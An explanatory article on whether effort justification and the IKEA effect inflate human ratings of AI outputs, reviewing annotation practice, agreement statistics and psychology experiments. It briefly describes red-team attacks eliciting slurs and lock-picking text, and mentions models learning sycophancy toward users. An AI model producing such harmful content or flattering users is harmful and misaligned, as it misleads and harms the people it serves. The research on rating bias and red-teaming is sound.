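# Effort justification and sunk investment in human raters of AI outputs

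## How people rate AI outputs, and where effort enters

Companies and researchers who build AI systems rely on people to rate the output. Some raters compare pairs of chatbot answers. Others try to provoke a model into saying something harmful and then score how far they got. Still others write exam questions for models, or mark long pieces of AI work such as legal documents and 3D designs. Much of this work is hard, and the hard part often comes before the rating. Psychologists call it effort justification when people value an outcome more than its quality warrants because they worked to obtain it. If raters of AI do this, their scores partly reflect their own effort. Few studies have tested this directly on AI raters, so much of the evidence comes from other settings, or from rating projects that recorded time, pay or authorship for some other purpose.

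### Four rating jobs

A preference annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people $3 each to finish a tutorial and judge ten such pairs. In one pair, a user asks for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then turns to the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. The paper shows the reading of one annotator, who lingered on the odd phrase about the weapon but still chose that response.

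Records of such choices make up preference data, which developers use mainly to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number estimating how much people would like the response. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. To fit the reward model, they use a standard formula that converts the first response's score minus the second's into the probability that a person picks the first. A difference of zero gives 50 percent, and a difference of one gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't include the annotator's reasons,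 so a bias in the choices can pass into the scores.

Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers hold conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. Some workers used a template, asking for an insulting term that started with a given letter for one group after another. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, then at the end of the conversation scored the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers used the picks to train a preference model for harmlessness. They used the scores, along with that model's ratings, to compare how well different AI models resisted attack.

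Question writers build benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems that physicists supplied, with answers a computer can check. One problem asks for the four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation about black strings, which are extended relatives of black holes. One of the original calculation's authors needed about a day to adapt it. Question writers judge both what the right answer is and how hard the question is, and readers use the difficulty judgment to interpret benchmark scores. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks and estimated how long each would take a professional. When other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, they needed 1.37 hours on average, compared with the writers'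 estimate of 1.70 hours.

A difficulty rating of this kind is a person's opinion about a task, and it can differ from how often anyone solves the task. Chandra and colleagues judged that a typical problem in their set would take a world expert about a day or less, and the best AI agent solved 49 of the 50. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* similarly reports that on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, AI success does not fall as the time a human professional needed goes up.

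The Remote Labor Index also uses expert graders, who compare an AI's files with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, as a 3D model and photorealistic pictures. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made similar comparisons across 44 occupations, with tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Other projects grade against a checklist. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI output on the items their research group, Epoch AI, would use to evaluate an employee. The leading models met 65 percent of the items, but the group would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. Judgments like these inform public estimates of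 how close AI is to doing paid jobs.

### Three kinds of effort

Raters can put effort into different stages of these jobs. Judging can involve reading both answers to the end, redoing a sum or opening the files. Producing the output or eliciting it from a model can also take effort, as when a red-teamer tries a fifth phrasing after four refusals. So can setting the task, which is how the physicist spent the day.

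The amount of effort raters put in does not correspond to how close they are to the thing rated. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison, far longer than red-teamers spent on a conversation, but the researchers had recruited the graders separately, and they spent all of that time judging. The red-teamers scored replies they had elicited themselves. An invested rater is someone who worked to produce, elicit or write the thing being rated, or who made something that competes with it. An uninvested rater has done none of that work, however long the judging takes.

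Raters can also become invested in a less obvious way, by competing with the AI. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave scientists three AI-written follow-ups to one of their own papers and asked whether each came close to the original in quality or impact. The AI papers were anonymous, but the scientists knew the original was theirs. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had 28 writers both produce texts and judge human texts against AI ones, but no writer judged their own work. This removed the most direct stake, though the writers were still comparing their colleagues' work with a machine's on an assignment they had labored over themselves.

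Preference annotators can also have put effort into the exchange they rate. The annotators who read about beef patties had written nothing, but in the interface Anthropic used for its early assistant models, the person who chose between two replies had also been holding the conversation. Lambert lists as unsettled whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the responses, a question he traces to the AI researcher John Schulman. The worry is sycophancy, meaning that a model learns to flatter whoever is asking, but the arrangement also means that annotators have already put work into the exchange when they rate it.

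Effort is also hard to gauge, because the available measures pick up different things. Time is the easiest to log. de Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse, which gave a reading time for each word. But a long reading time may reflect care, confusion or a faulty mouse. People can also report how strained they felt, but this need not match the time they spent. The red-teamers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues mostly enjoyed the work, and they could finish at least two sets of five conversations in an hour, so a typical conversation took six minutes or less.

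A rater has money at stake when the rating itself affects how much they gain or lose. A flat $3 for ten pairs doesn't meet this condition, because the rater earns the same whichever response wins. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) paid essay graders $15 plus a chance at a $10 bonus, and told them that the chance improved if their scores resembled other graders' scores for the same essays. Such a bonus gives graders a reason to work harder, but also a reason to guess what everyone else will say.

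### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually check ratings by asking whether different raters give the same ones. Inter-rater agreement is how far they do so beyond chance. The correction for chance matters because two people who tick boxes at random will still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the simplest of the statistics, applies it to two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

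A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

Suppose 40 out of 100 red-team attacks actually succeeded. Ana and Ben, who both tend to be generous, rate all 100. So do Carla and Dev, who make many mistakes but aren't consistently generous or harsh.

| | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "success" | 55 | 30 |
| Both say "failure" | 35 | 50 |
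| They split (half each way) | 10 | 20 |
| Successes counted by each rater | 60 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Ana and Ben each say "success" 60 percent of the time. By chance alone, they would both say "success" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of cases and both say "failure" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, for an expected agreement of 0.52. Their observed agreement is 0.90, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.79, which most researchers would be glad to report. Yet they counted 50 percent more successes than there were, while Carla and Dev got the total right and had a lower kappa. Kappa compares raters only with one another, so a bias they all share doesn't lower it and may well raise it.

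Ordinary management can introduce shared bias. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early and influential use of preference data, screened its annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent. This is a sensible way to get what the researchers want, but it also means that high agreement afterwards is partly a result of the hiring. The essay graders' bonus would have a similar effect.

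Two statistics related to Cohen's kappa are very common in this literature. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing ratings and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Raw percentage agreement can be much higher than either. Ten experts reviewed 45 medical questions for *MTBBench* (2025), with a mean pairwise agreement of 0.94. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha were both 0.79, probably because most questions got the same verdict, which made chance agreement high. The choice of scale also affects agreement scores. Ganguli and colleagues got a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 for attack success on the five-point scale, and 0.49 after collapsing the same ratings into success or failure.

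Agreement between annotators is low in preference annotation. De Langis and colleagues report an alpha of 0.25. If the two options are chosen about equally often, this means two annotators agree on roughly 62 or 63 of every 100 comparisons, compared with 50 by chance.

### What a difference in ratings could mean

The central question is whether two people who judge the same output by the same standard rate it differently when only their prior effort differs. Both must see the identical transcript or file. They must also judge the same quality, so if they are asked how harmful a reply is, for instance, neither should rate how clever the attack was instead. Effort could shift ratings in either direction. A red-teamer might overrate a success that took an hour to get, while a scientist who spent two years on a paper might mark down an AI-generated follow-up to it.

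Some differences between raters are random noise, which shrinks when one averages over more people. One person's ratings can also vary randomly from one occasion to the next. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their preference judgments after three days. Across 75 comparisons, they favored the same response 68 percent of the time, and effort had no obvious role in the changes.

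Bias shifts ratings in one direction, and averaging over more raters who share the bias doesn't remove it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that apparent noise in preference data can also shift ratings in one direction. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, mean ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas random noise should have left the mean roughly unchanged. Effort justification would be a bias of this kind, with its direction set by the rater's own past work.

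A rater who worked harder may know more about the output. For one of the Remote Labor Index projects, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the finished room, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge who looked only at the picture would have rated the work much higher than a judge who opened the 3D file. The ratings would differ because of effort, and the judge who worked harder would be right. Similarly, a red-teamer who has watched the model refuse several times may understand better than any later reader what the final reply revealed.

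Effort also doesn't guarantee that a rater knows the right answer. Chandra and colleagues at first marked the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, wrong on several problems besides the one it actually failed. When they checked with the physicists who had written those problems, they found that the physicists' solutions were wrong and the agent's answers were correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. Of 98 apparent failures on 202 physics questions, it attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark and 8 to the model. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) estimates that reviewers had three to five minutes to screen each question submitted to the exam.

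## Effort justification: valuing what was costly to obtain

Effort justification, or overvaluing something because one worked for it, is easily confused with ordinary enthusiasm. Someone who drives two hours to see a film may think more of it than someone who walked to the local cinema, but people who drive that far usually wanted to see it more to begin with. Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), pointed out the same problem with clubs that have harsh initiations. Only keen applicants put up with the initiation, so the members would like the club more than average even if the ordeal changed nobody's mind. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to assign the effort at random.

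### The dissonance account

The standard explanation comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who published his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people supposedly relieve by changing one of them. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, Festinger held that the amount of discomfort depends on the proportion of conflicting beliefs to supporting ones, with important beliefs counting for more. Applied to effort, the theory runs as follows:

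1. A person chooses to do something unpleasant in order to get an outcome.
2. The outcome turns out to have flaws, as most outcomes do.
3. "I went through all that for this" conflicts with "this isn't very good."
4. The conflict is uncomfortable, and the person wants to be rid of it.
5. The effort is in the past, so the person can only change a belief: either the effort wasn't so bad, or the outcome is better than it seemed.
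6. The worse the effort was, the harder it is to play down, so the person's opinion of the outcome rises instead.

A red-teamer who has just spent an hour getting a chatbot to produce one vague paragraph about picking locks is at step three.

A good outside reason for making the effort, such as money, should weaken the conflict, because it adds a supporting belief. *When numbers fail* describes an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith in which people did two long, monotonous tasks and then, for either $1 or $20, told another student that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $20 afterwards rated the tasks as less enjoyable than those paid $1 did. On the dissonance account, $20 was reason enough to tell the lie, while people paid only $1 came to believe that the tasks hadn't been so dull.

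### The initiation experiments

Aronson and Mills told 63 college women that they were joining a series of group discussions on the psychology of sex, and randomly assigned 21 to each of three conditions. In the severe condition, each woman first took an "embarrassment test" by reading 12 obscene words and two vivid sex scenes aloud to the experimenter. In the mild condition, she read five tamer words, such as "virgin" and "petting." The third group joined without a test. Each woman then listened over headphones to a recording that she thought was a live discussion. In it, three students talked about sexual behavior in animals, mumbling, contradicting themselves and leaving sentences unfinished. The experimenter also said that the other members had joined before the test existed, so that a woman would not like them more for having gone through it too.

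The women rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales, most of them running from 0 to 15. The average sums were:

| | No initiation | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion (9 scales) | 80.2 | 81.8 | 97.6 |
| Group members (8 scales) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 97.7 |
| Total, as printed | 166.7 | 171.1 | 195.3 |

The printed total for the women with no initiation is about three points lower than the sum of its two parts, so one of those figures must be wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison between the severe and mild groups. The severe group's total was 24 points higher, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. The gap was also wider in ratings of the discussion than in ratings of the people in it. This fits the theory, since the discussion had disappointed the women, though Aronson and Mills also suggested that students were reluctant to criticize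 other students.

Two details matter when applying the result elsewhere. The mild initiation had no appreciable effect, and Aronson and Mills concluded that an initiation has to be unpleasant enough to count as a real investment. The discussion may also have been less disappointing than they intended, since women who went through no initiation still gave it about 9 points per scale, a little above the middle.

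Reading sex scenes aloud could have raised the ratings for other reasons. It might have aroused the women or made them curious about the group. They might have felt relieved that the discussion was so tame, or pleased with themselves for passing the test. Or the discussion might have seemed pleasant by contrast with the reading. Gerard and Mathewson designed their replication, *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), to rule out such alternatives.

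They replaced the sex scenes with electric shocks, which ruled out arousal and curiosity about sex as explanations. According to the British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015), half the participants thought the shocks were part of a screening test for a discussion club, and the other half thought they were only in a psychology experiment. Some people in each half got weak shocks and others got strong ones, which most of them called extremely unpleasant. Everyone then heard a worthless discussion about cheating in college. Among those who thought they were joining the club, people who had received strong shocks rated both the discussion and its members more highly. Strong shocks did not have this effect in the other half.

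This comparison is the most informative part of either experiment. Relief and contrast should affect anyone who goes from a painful shock to a dull recording, whatever they think the shock was for. Gerard and Mathewson also told some people that they had passed the test, and those people liked the group less, so pride in passing can't explain the result either. Still, the argument against contrast depends on showing that an effect is larger in one condition than in another, which takes more participants than showing that it exists.

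### Contrast and self-perception

Alessandri, Darcheville and Zentall revived the contrast account in *Cognitive Dissonance in Children* (2008), partly because young children and pigeons show a similar preference for rewards that followed harder work. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which discusses the pigeon research, asks whether animals have beliefs, let alone care whether their behavior is consistent with them. The contrast account doesn't require such beliefs. It holds that a reward feels better after hard work than after easy work because the improvement is bigger.

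Another rival explanation is self-perception, the idea that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning illustrates it with an experiment in which an adult forbade children to play with a favorite toy, under either a mild or a severe threat. A child who leaves the toy alone after a mild threat may conclude that it isn't very appealing, while a child who faced a severe threat already knows why they left it alone. Similarly, someone who has worked hard for a thing may infer that they value it, without feeling any discomfort.

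People may also infer quality from their own effort. Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille (2014), in *Work More, Then Feel More*, had 35 students write an advertising slogan. They told some to take their time and generate as many ideas as possible, and others to settle for the first one that came to mind. Students in the first group thought their slogans were better, but independent judges saw no difference. The students could have misjudged quality in this way simply by assuming that work improves results, which is usually sensible. However, they had written the slogans themselves, so fondness for their own creations may have contributed. *Counterfinality* offers another reading of Aronson and Mills, in which people see a step toward a goal as more effective when it has some other drawback.

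The three main accounts agree that hard work can raise a rating. They disagree about when:

| Situation | Dissonance | Contrast | Self-perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater had no choice about the effort | Little effect | Same effect | Little effect |
| Generous pay explains the effort | Weaker | Same effect | Weaker |
| The effort had nothing to do with the output | No effect | Same effect | No effect |
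| The rater takes a long break before rating | Lasts | Fades | Lasts |
| The rater blames the discomfort on a stuffy room | Weaker | Same effect | Same effect |

It is hard to tell dissonance from self-perception using ratings alone, and the difference may not matter much to a company that collects them. Contrast differs from both in practice, because it would raise the score of whatever output came next in the queue, even one the rater had done nothing to produce, and might disappear after a short break.

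### The replication record

Studies of real initiations have given the theory little support. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, compared newcomers to two Dutch student organizations. One kept about 200 women at a campsite for a week with little sleep or food, had them dig ditches, and held roll calls that could last four hours. Evening gatherings followed that week, and older members might humiliate the newcomers there. The other let its 47 newcomers keep their own clothes and watches and use alcohol and cannabis. They found no sign that the severe initiation made people like their organization more. How severe newcomers found the initiation was almost unrelated to how much they liked the group afterwards (correlation −0.04), and those in a more depressed mood liked it less.

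Lodewijkx and Syroit acknowledge that students were not randomly assigned to these organizations, which also differed in size, politics and the sex of their members. Their result therefore can't refute the laboratory experiments, but it suggests that misery lasting weeks instead of minutes may lower people's liking for the group that inflicts it.

Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, ran a laboratory experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward just for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people got the reward. The British Psychological Society's article describes this as a failed replication and attributes the failure to the use of subtraction problems, which were nothing like a real initiation. That may be a fair defense of research on hazing, but it applies less well to AI raters, whose work is much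 more like subtraction than like receiving electric shocks.

In another experiment with similarly tedious work, *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* (Harmon-Jones, Clarke and colleagues, 2020), 82 people judged single digits in sets of ten. The low-effort group applied one rule throughout a set, such as whether each number was odd or even, while the high-effort group switched between two rules. After each set, participants won 40 cents or lost 20, and the researchers measured an electrical brain response that is normally larger for rewards. The response was practically the same in both groups. Within the high-effort group, people who found the task more difficult did have a larger response (a correlation of 0.31), which the researchers took as partial support for the theory. But the experiment did not control how difficult each person found the task, so the correlation could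 have other causes. The two versions also may not have differed enough in difficulty to produce an effect, since participants rated the hard one 4.6 and the easy one 3.7 on a seven-point scale.

The largest test of cognitive dissonance used a different method, induced compliance, in which people argue for something they oppose and researchers check whether their opinion shifts to match. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) covered 4,898 students recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students who argued against their own views wrote in favor of higher tuition fees at their university. Experimenters reminded the high-choice group that writing the essay was voluntary, and told the low-choice group to begin. A third group wrote about other topics that a university committee might look into.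 According to dissonance theory, students who felt free to refuse couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should have moved further toward supporting the policy.

The high-choice group did not support the policy more than the low-choice group. The main analysis included 3,822 students after exclusions. On a nine-point scale of support, the high-choice group averaged 2.60 and the low-choice group 2.66, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The reminder did make the high-choice group feel considerably freer to decline (6.50 against 4.44, also out of nine). The laboratories also found that students who had argued for the policy were less hostile to it than students who had written about something else. This could be because both essay groups felt dissonance, or because people find their own arguments persuasive.

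Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied to several commentaries on behalf of the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who had also worked on the digit experiment, had objected that the low-choice group felt moderately free, so its members may have experienced dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues had reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher felt choice in their low-choice groups, yet researchers had still read them as support for the theory. They also argued that students with strong opinions may both feel less free and change their minds less, which would produce the correlation without any dissonance.

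The Harmon-Joneses also objected that a short filler task before the essay may have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a filler task can remove would hardly ever appear in real life. This reply applies fairly strongly to raters, who typically work through one item after another. In a third commentary, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues noted that differences between laboratories rarely explain failed replications in general.

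The students in the 39 laboratories wrote for at most five minutes, then gave their opinion of a policy. None of them had worked to obtain anything, so the study did not test effort justification and is not evidence for or against the contrast account. It does weaken the case for the dissonance explanation, partly because induced compliance had looked like the theory's best evidence. Vaidis and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.81 standard deviations for induced compliance, larger than for several other kinds of dissonance experiment.

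The older studies were also small. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies and found an average of 17 people per condition. Researchers would need 86 per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is typical of social psychology. Aronson and Mills had 21 per condition, which gave them only about a 25 percent chance of detecting an effect that size. Any significant difference they found would have to be at least 0.6 standard deviations, and so would exaggerate the true effect. Their finding of roughly 0.7 is therefore compatible with a much smaller effect, and by itself is weak evidence of any effect.

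### When effort lowers value

People also count the effort of getting something against its value. In an experiment by Bushong and colleagues, people bid less for a snack behind a large Plexiglas barrier than for one at the same distance with nothing in the way, although the bidding alone determined whether they got it. Gross, Woelbert and Strobel (2015), in *The Fox and the Grapes*, suspected that people were marking the snacks down for the trouble of reaching them. They put wristbands on students' arms and, for half the snacks, loaded each wristband with 4.5 kilograms of metal. When the snack was in front of them, students bid an average of €1.33 without the weights and 10 cents less with them. When they saw only the snack's name on a screen, the weights made no significant difference.

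In both experiments the effort still lay ahead, whereas effort justification concerns effort that people have already made. The same rater might be put off by a 40-page answer and skim it, but think well of it if they read all 40 pages. Past effort can also lower the value people place on an outcome. Gross and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which activity in a region associated with reward was higher when people had worked less for a good outcome. Harmon-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these two lines of research make opposite predictions and that nobody has reconciled them. They suggest that effort raises value mainly when people believe the reward depends on it, which fits the difference Gerard and Mathewson found between people joining a club and people in an experiment.

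### The argument for paid raters

If the dissonance account is right, effort will inflate a rater's scores when the effort was unpleasant, the rater chose it freely, pay doesn't explain it, the outcome was disappointing, and the rater can feel better by raising the score. No experiment in this literature involved people rating AI outputs, so applying the account to them is an inference. For example, three people might each spend an hour attacking a chatbot, get one weakly harmful answer, and score the attack from 0 to 4. One is a crowdworker who earns a fixed fee per conversation, another is a volunteer who does it in the evenings, and the third is a salaried chemist whose employer has assigned her to the project.

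Effort justification requires unpleasant effort, and red-teaming may not be unpleasant. The crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues mostly enjoyed it, and their conversations were short. Enjoyable work needs no justifying, and the mild initiation suggests that slight discomfort has no effect. But a short task can still be unpleasant enough. The severe initiation consisted of a dozen words and two passages, and red-teamers sometimes have to read and write worse. The crowdworker has the most reason to resent a long conversation, because every extra minute lowers their hourly pay. The volunteer probably likes the puzzle, since they chose to do it. The chemist might enjoy the work or dislike it.

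**The rater chose it freely.** The volunteer clearly did. The crowdworker could have skipped the item, though someone who needs the money may not feel very free. The chemist chose her job but not this task, and can tell herself that her manager wanted it done. According to the theory, this should protect her from effort justification. The 39-laboratory study gives some reason to doubt that choice matters so much, so she may be less protected than the theory implies.

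**Pay doesn't always explain the effort.** A salary is enough to explain the chemist's hour, unless she did it unpaid on a Sunday. The volunteer gets no money but may have other good reasons, such as curiosity or a reputation among fellow red-teamers, and these should reduce dissonance just as money does. The crowdworker's case depends on how the fee works. If the fee is set for a ten-minute conversation and the work takes an hour, it explains only the first ten minutes. Flat fees could therefore leave people with the most effort to justify on the hardest items, where an inflated score would also be most misleading.

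**The outcome was disappointing.** All three got a weak answer, but only the volunteer, who set out to break the model, has clearly failed to get what they worked for. The crowdworker was working for the fee and will receive it in full. The chemist wanted to know how well the chatbot resists attack, and an hour of resistance is a good finding. The same reasoning suggests that people who only read and judge outputs have little to justify, however hard they work, because they were never trying to obtain the output.

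Raising the score would help a rater feel better about the effort, but so would deciding that the hour wasn't so bad, blaming the instructions, or concluding that it doesn't matter. Aronson and Mills asked their participants to rate only the discussion and the people in it, so the results would not show whether a woman had played down her embarrassment instead. A loosely defined scale from 0 to 4 lets all three raters score generously. The chemist has less freedom to do so if she has to apply written criteria that her colleagues will check, as does the volunteer if they publish the transcript. A crowdworker whose bonus depends on agreeing with other raters has a reason not to inflate the score, unless the others also spent an hour on the same attack.

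Effort justification should distort scores for single outputs more than choices between pairs, unless one of the pair took more work to get. If someone works hard on a conversation and then picks the better of two replies, the same effort went into getting both. That effort may make both replies look better, but it needn't change which one they pick, and the reward model is trained only on the pick.

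None of the three clearly meets all five conditions. The volunteer meets most of them but may well have enjoyed the hour. The crowdworker whose item ran long had a miserable time but was working for the fee. If contrast is the real mechanism, only the unpleasantness matters, and the crowdworker becomes the one to worry about. The inflated score might then belong to an easy attack that came straight after the hour-long one, rather than to the hour-long attack itself.

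## The IKEA effect: overrating what one helped to make

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one made or assembled it oneself. It is narrower than effort justification, which also covers things people worked for but did not make, such as a place in a discussion club. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named it after the Swedish furniture company, whose customers assemble much of what they buy. Their paper, *The IKEA Effect*, begins with the older example of instant cake mixes. American housewives resisted the mixes when they came out in the 1950s, apparently because they made baking too easy. Manufacturers then changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, and more people bought the mixes, though probably for several reasons.

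Many raters of AI outputs can claim some part in making what they rate. Someone who spends ten minutes describing a picture to an image generator may well think of the picture as theirs, though so little effort hardly needs justifying. If the IKEA effect applies to AI outputs, raters could inflate their scores after short, pleasant work that went well, when dissonance theory gives little reason to expect inflation.

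### Boxes, origami and Lego

Norton and colleagues ran four experiments in which people bid their own money for things. In three of them, each person named the most they would pay, and the experimenters then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the item at the price drawn. Under these rules, people do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. If a box is worth 80 cents to someone and they bid a dollar, they have to overpay if the price comes out at 90 cents. If they bid 50 cents and the price comes out at 60, they miss a bargain.

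| Item | People in the experiment | Makers' average bid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people who inspected a ready-made box |
| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami |
| Lego set, built | 118 (all three Lego groups) | $0.84 | $0.42 for their partner's set |
| Lego set, built and then taken apart | | $0.43 | $0.29 for their partner's set |
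| Lego set, received ready-made | | $0.32 (not makers) | $0.26 for their partner's set |
| Storage box, finished | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who stopped two steps early |

The storage box was plain and black, so nobody could adapt it to their own taste or expect to impress anyone with it. People who assembled it still bid 63 percent more than people who only inspected it. They also liked it more, rating it 3.81 against 2.50 on a seven-point scale, although 3.81 is slightly below the midpoint.

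A bid can include sentiment, so it is a poor guide to how good the bidder thinks an object is. A parent might pay a lot for a child's drawing without thinking it is good. The origami experiment partly addresses this problem. The makers bid 23 cents for their own work, close to the 27 cents that another group offered for frogs and cranes made by experienced folders. Norton and colleagues also had 14 more students fold cranes and asked what the average student at their university would bid for them. These students guessed 21 cents, about the same as their own bids, but people in the main experiment who hadn't made the origami offered only 5 cents. So the makers seem to have misjudged how good their work looked to others, though 14 students is a very small sample.

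The Lego experiment used sets of 10 to 12 pieces and a different kind of auction, in which two people each bid on their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder paid what they had offered. People who had built a set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's. Those who built a set and then took it apart had done more work and handled the pieces for longer, but they bid only 14 cents more for their own, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is hard to explain if effort alone raises value.

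The experiments suggest that finishing adds a good deal to the effect, but they are weaker evidence for Norton and colleagues' conclusion that the effect disappears when people destroy their work or leave it unfinished. The gap in the Lego experiment shrank from 42 cents to 14, and an experiment with a group of 40 people could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. The last experiment compared people who finished a box with people who stopped early, but had no group that built nothing, so it can't show whether half-building a box raises its value. Comparing across experiments doesn't help much either, because people who finished the same kind of box bid 78 cents in one experiment and $1.46 in the other.

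If the IKEA effect depends on success, it and effort justification would inflate different scores. On the dissonance account of effort justification, a disappointing outcome leaves the rater with more to justify. The IKEA effect, by contrast, might lead a rater to overrate a picture that came out well on the tenth attempt, but should not make them fonder of one that failed.

### Effort, pride and ownership

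Researchers have proposed three main causes of the IKEA effect. One is effort, as in the initiation experiments. Another is pride in one's competence, which a finished object demonstrates. The third is ownership. People tend to feel that what they make is theirs, and they value things they own more than identical things they don't, a tendency economists call the endowment effect.

These explanations predict inflated scores from different people, so it matters which is right. If effort is the cause, a user who revised a picture twenty times should overrate it more than one who got a good picture from the first prompt. If pride is the cause, the inflation should depend on how much credit the user takes for the result. If ownership is the cause, labeling the picture "yours" might be enough to inflate its score.

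Koster, Sharot and colleagues (2015), in *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain*, separated making a thing from believing one had made it. They showed people pictures of 80 Converse shoes that differed only in color and pattern, and asked what price each should sell for to an average customer. The participants then spent about 80 minutes at a computer, where they followed instructions to put together half of the designs on the company's website and watched videos of the same process for the other half. Afterwards they priced every shoe again and said whether they had made it or watched. With so many similar shoes, they were wrong about this 47.5 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

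People raised their prices for shoes they believed they had made, and it made no detectable difference whether they were right. But people might have assumed they had made whichever shoes they had come to like. So in a second experiment, Koster and colleagues hid the shoes while people made them or watched them being made, and later told people which ones they had made. Half of this information was false. People again priced the shoes according to what they had been told rather than which ones they had actually made.

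These were small experiments, with 19 and 26 people in the analysis, and the second result was borderline (p = 0.05), though it was clearer among the 16 people who never suspected that the information was unreliable. Someone who reads "you created" just before pricing a shoe may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and the questions about suspicion didn't cover that. The experiments gave effort little chance to matter, since each shoe took only about a minute, and Koster and colleagues say that real effort might raise value further. A person who wrongly believes that they made a shoe also believes that they did the work, so remembered effort could still be the cause. The result does suggest that people work out the value of their creations afterwards, partly from what they think they did. Participants also gave a price for other people, which is closer to a quality rating than a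 bid for oneself is.

Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022), in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, tested the ownership explanation with 128 children aged five and six, half in Bristol and half in Pune, India. Each child divided ten coins between a foam monster and another toy to show how much each was worth. The next day, the children sat in pairs and built either one monster together or one each. They then valued the monster they had built and an identical copy. On average, they gave their own monster 1.06 coins more than they had given the monster the day before, and the copy 0.27 coins less. When asked which monster they liked best, 81 children chose their own, 32 chose the copy, and 15 thought they were the same.

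Marsh and colleagues found that the effect was about as large for shared monsters as for individual ones, in both countries. They had predicted that the British children, whose society puts more weight on independence, would value shared monsters less. The result is weak evidence against ownership as the cause, since one might expect ownership to make children value a shared monster less than one that was all theirs. It is weak because the study didn't measure how far the children felt that they owned the monsters, and a child may feel that a shared toy is fully theirs. The effort explanation is no better supported. In a 2018 study with children that Marsh and colleagues cite, neither the amount of effort nor a prominent display of the finished object changed how much the child valued it.

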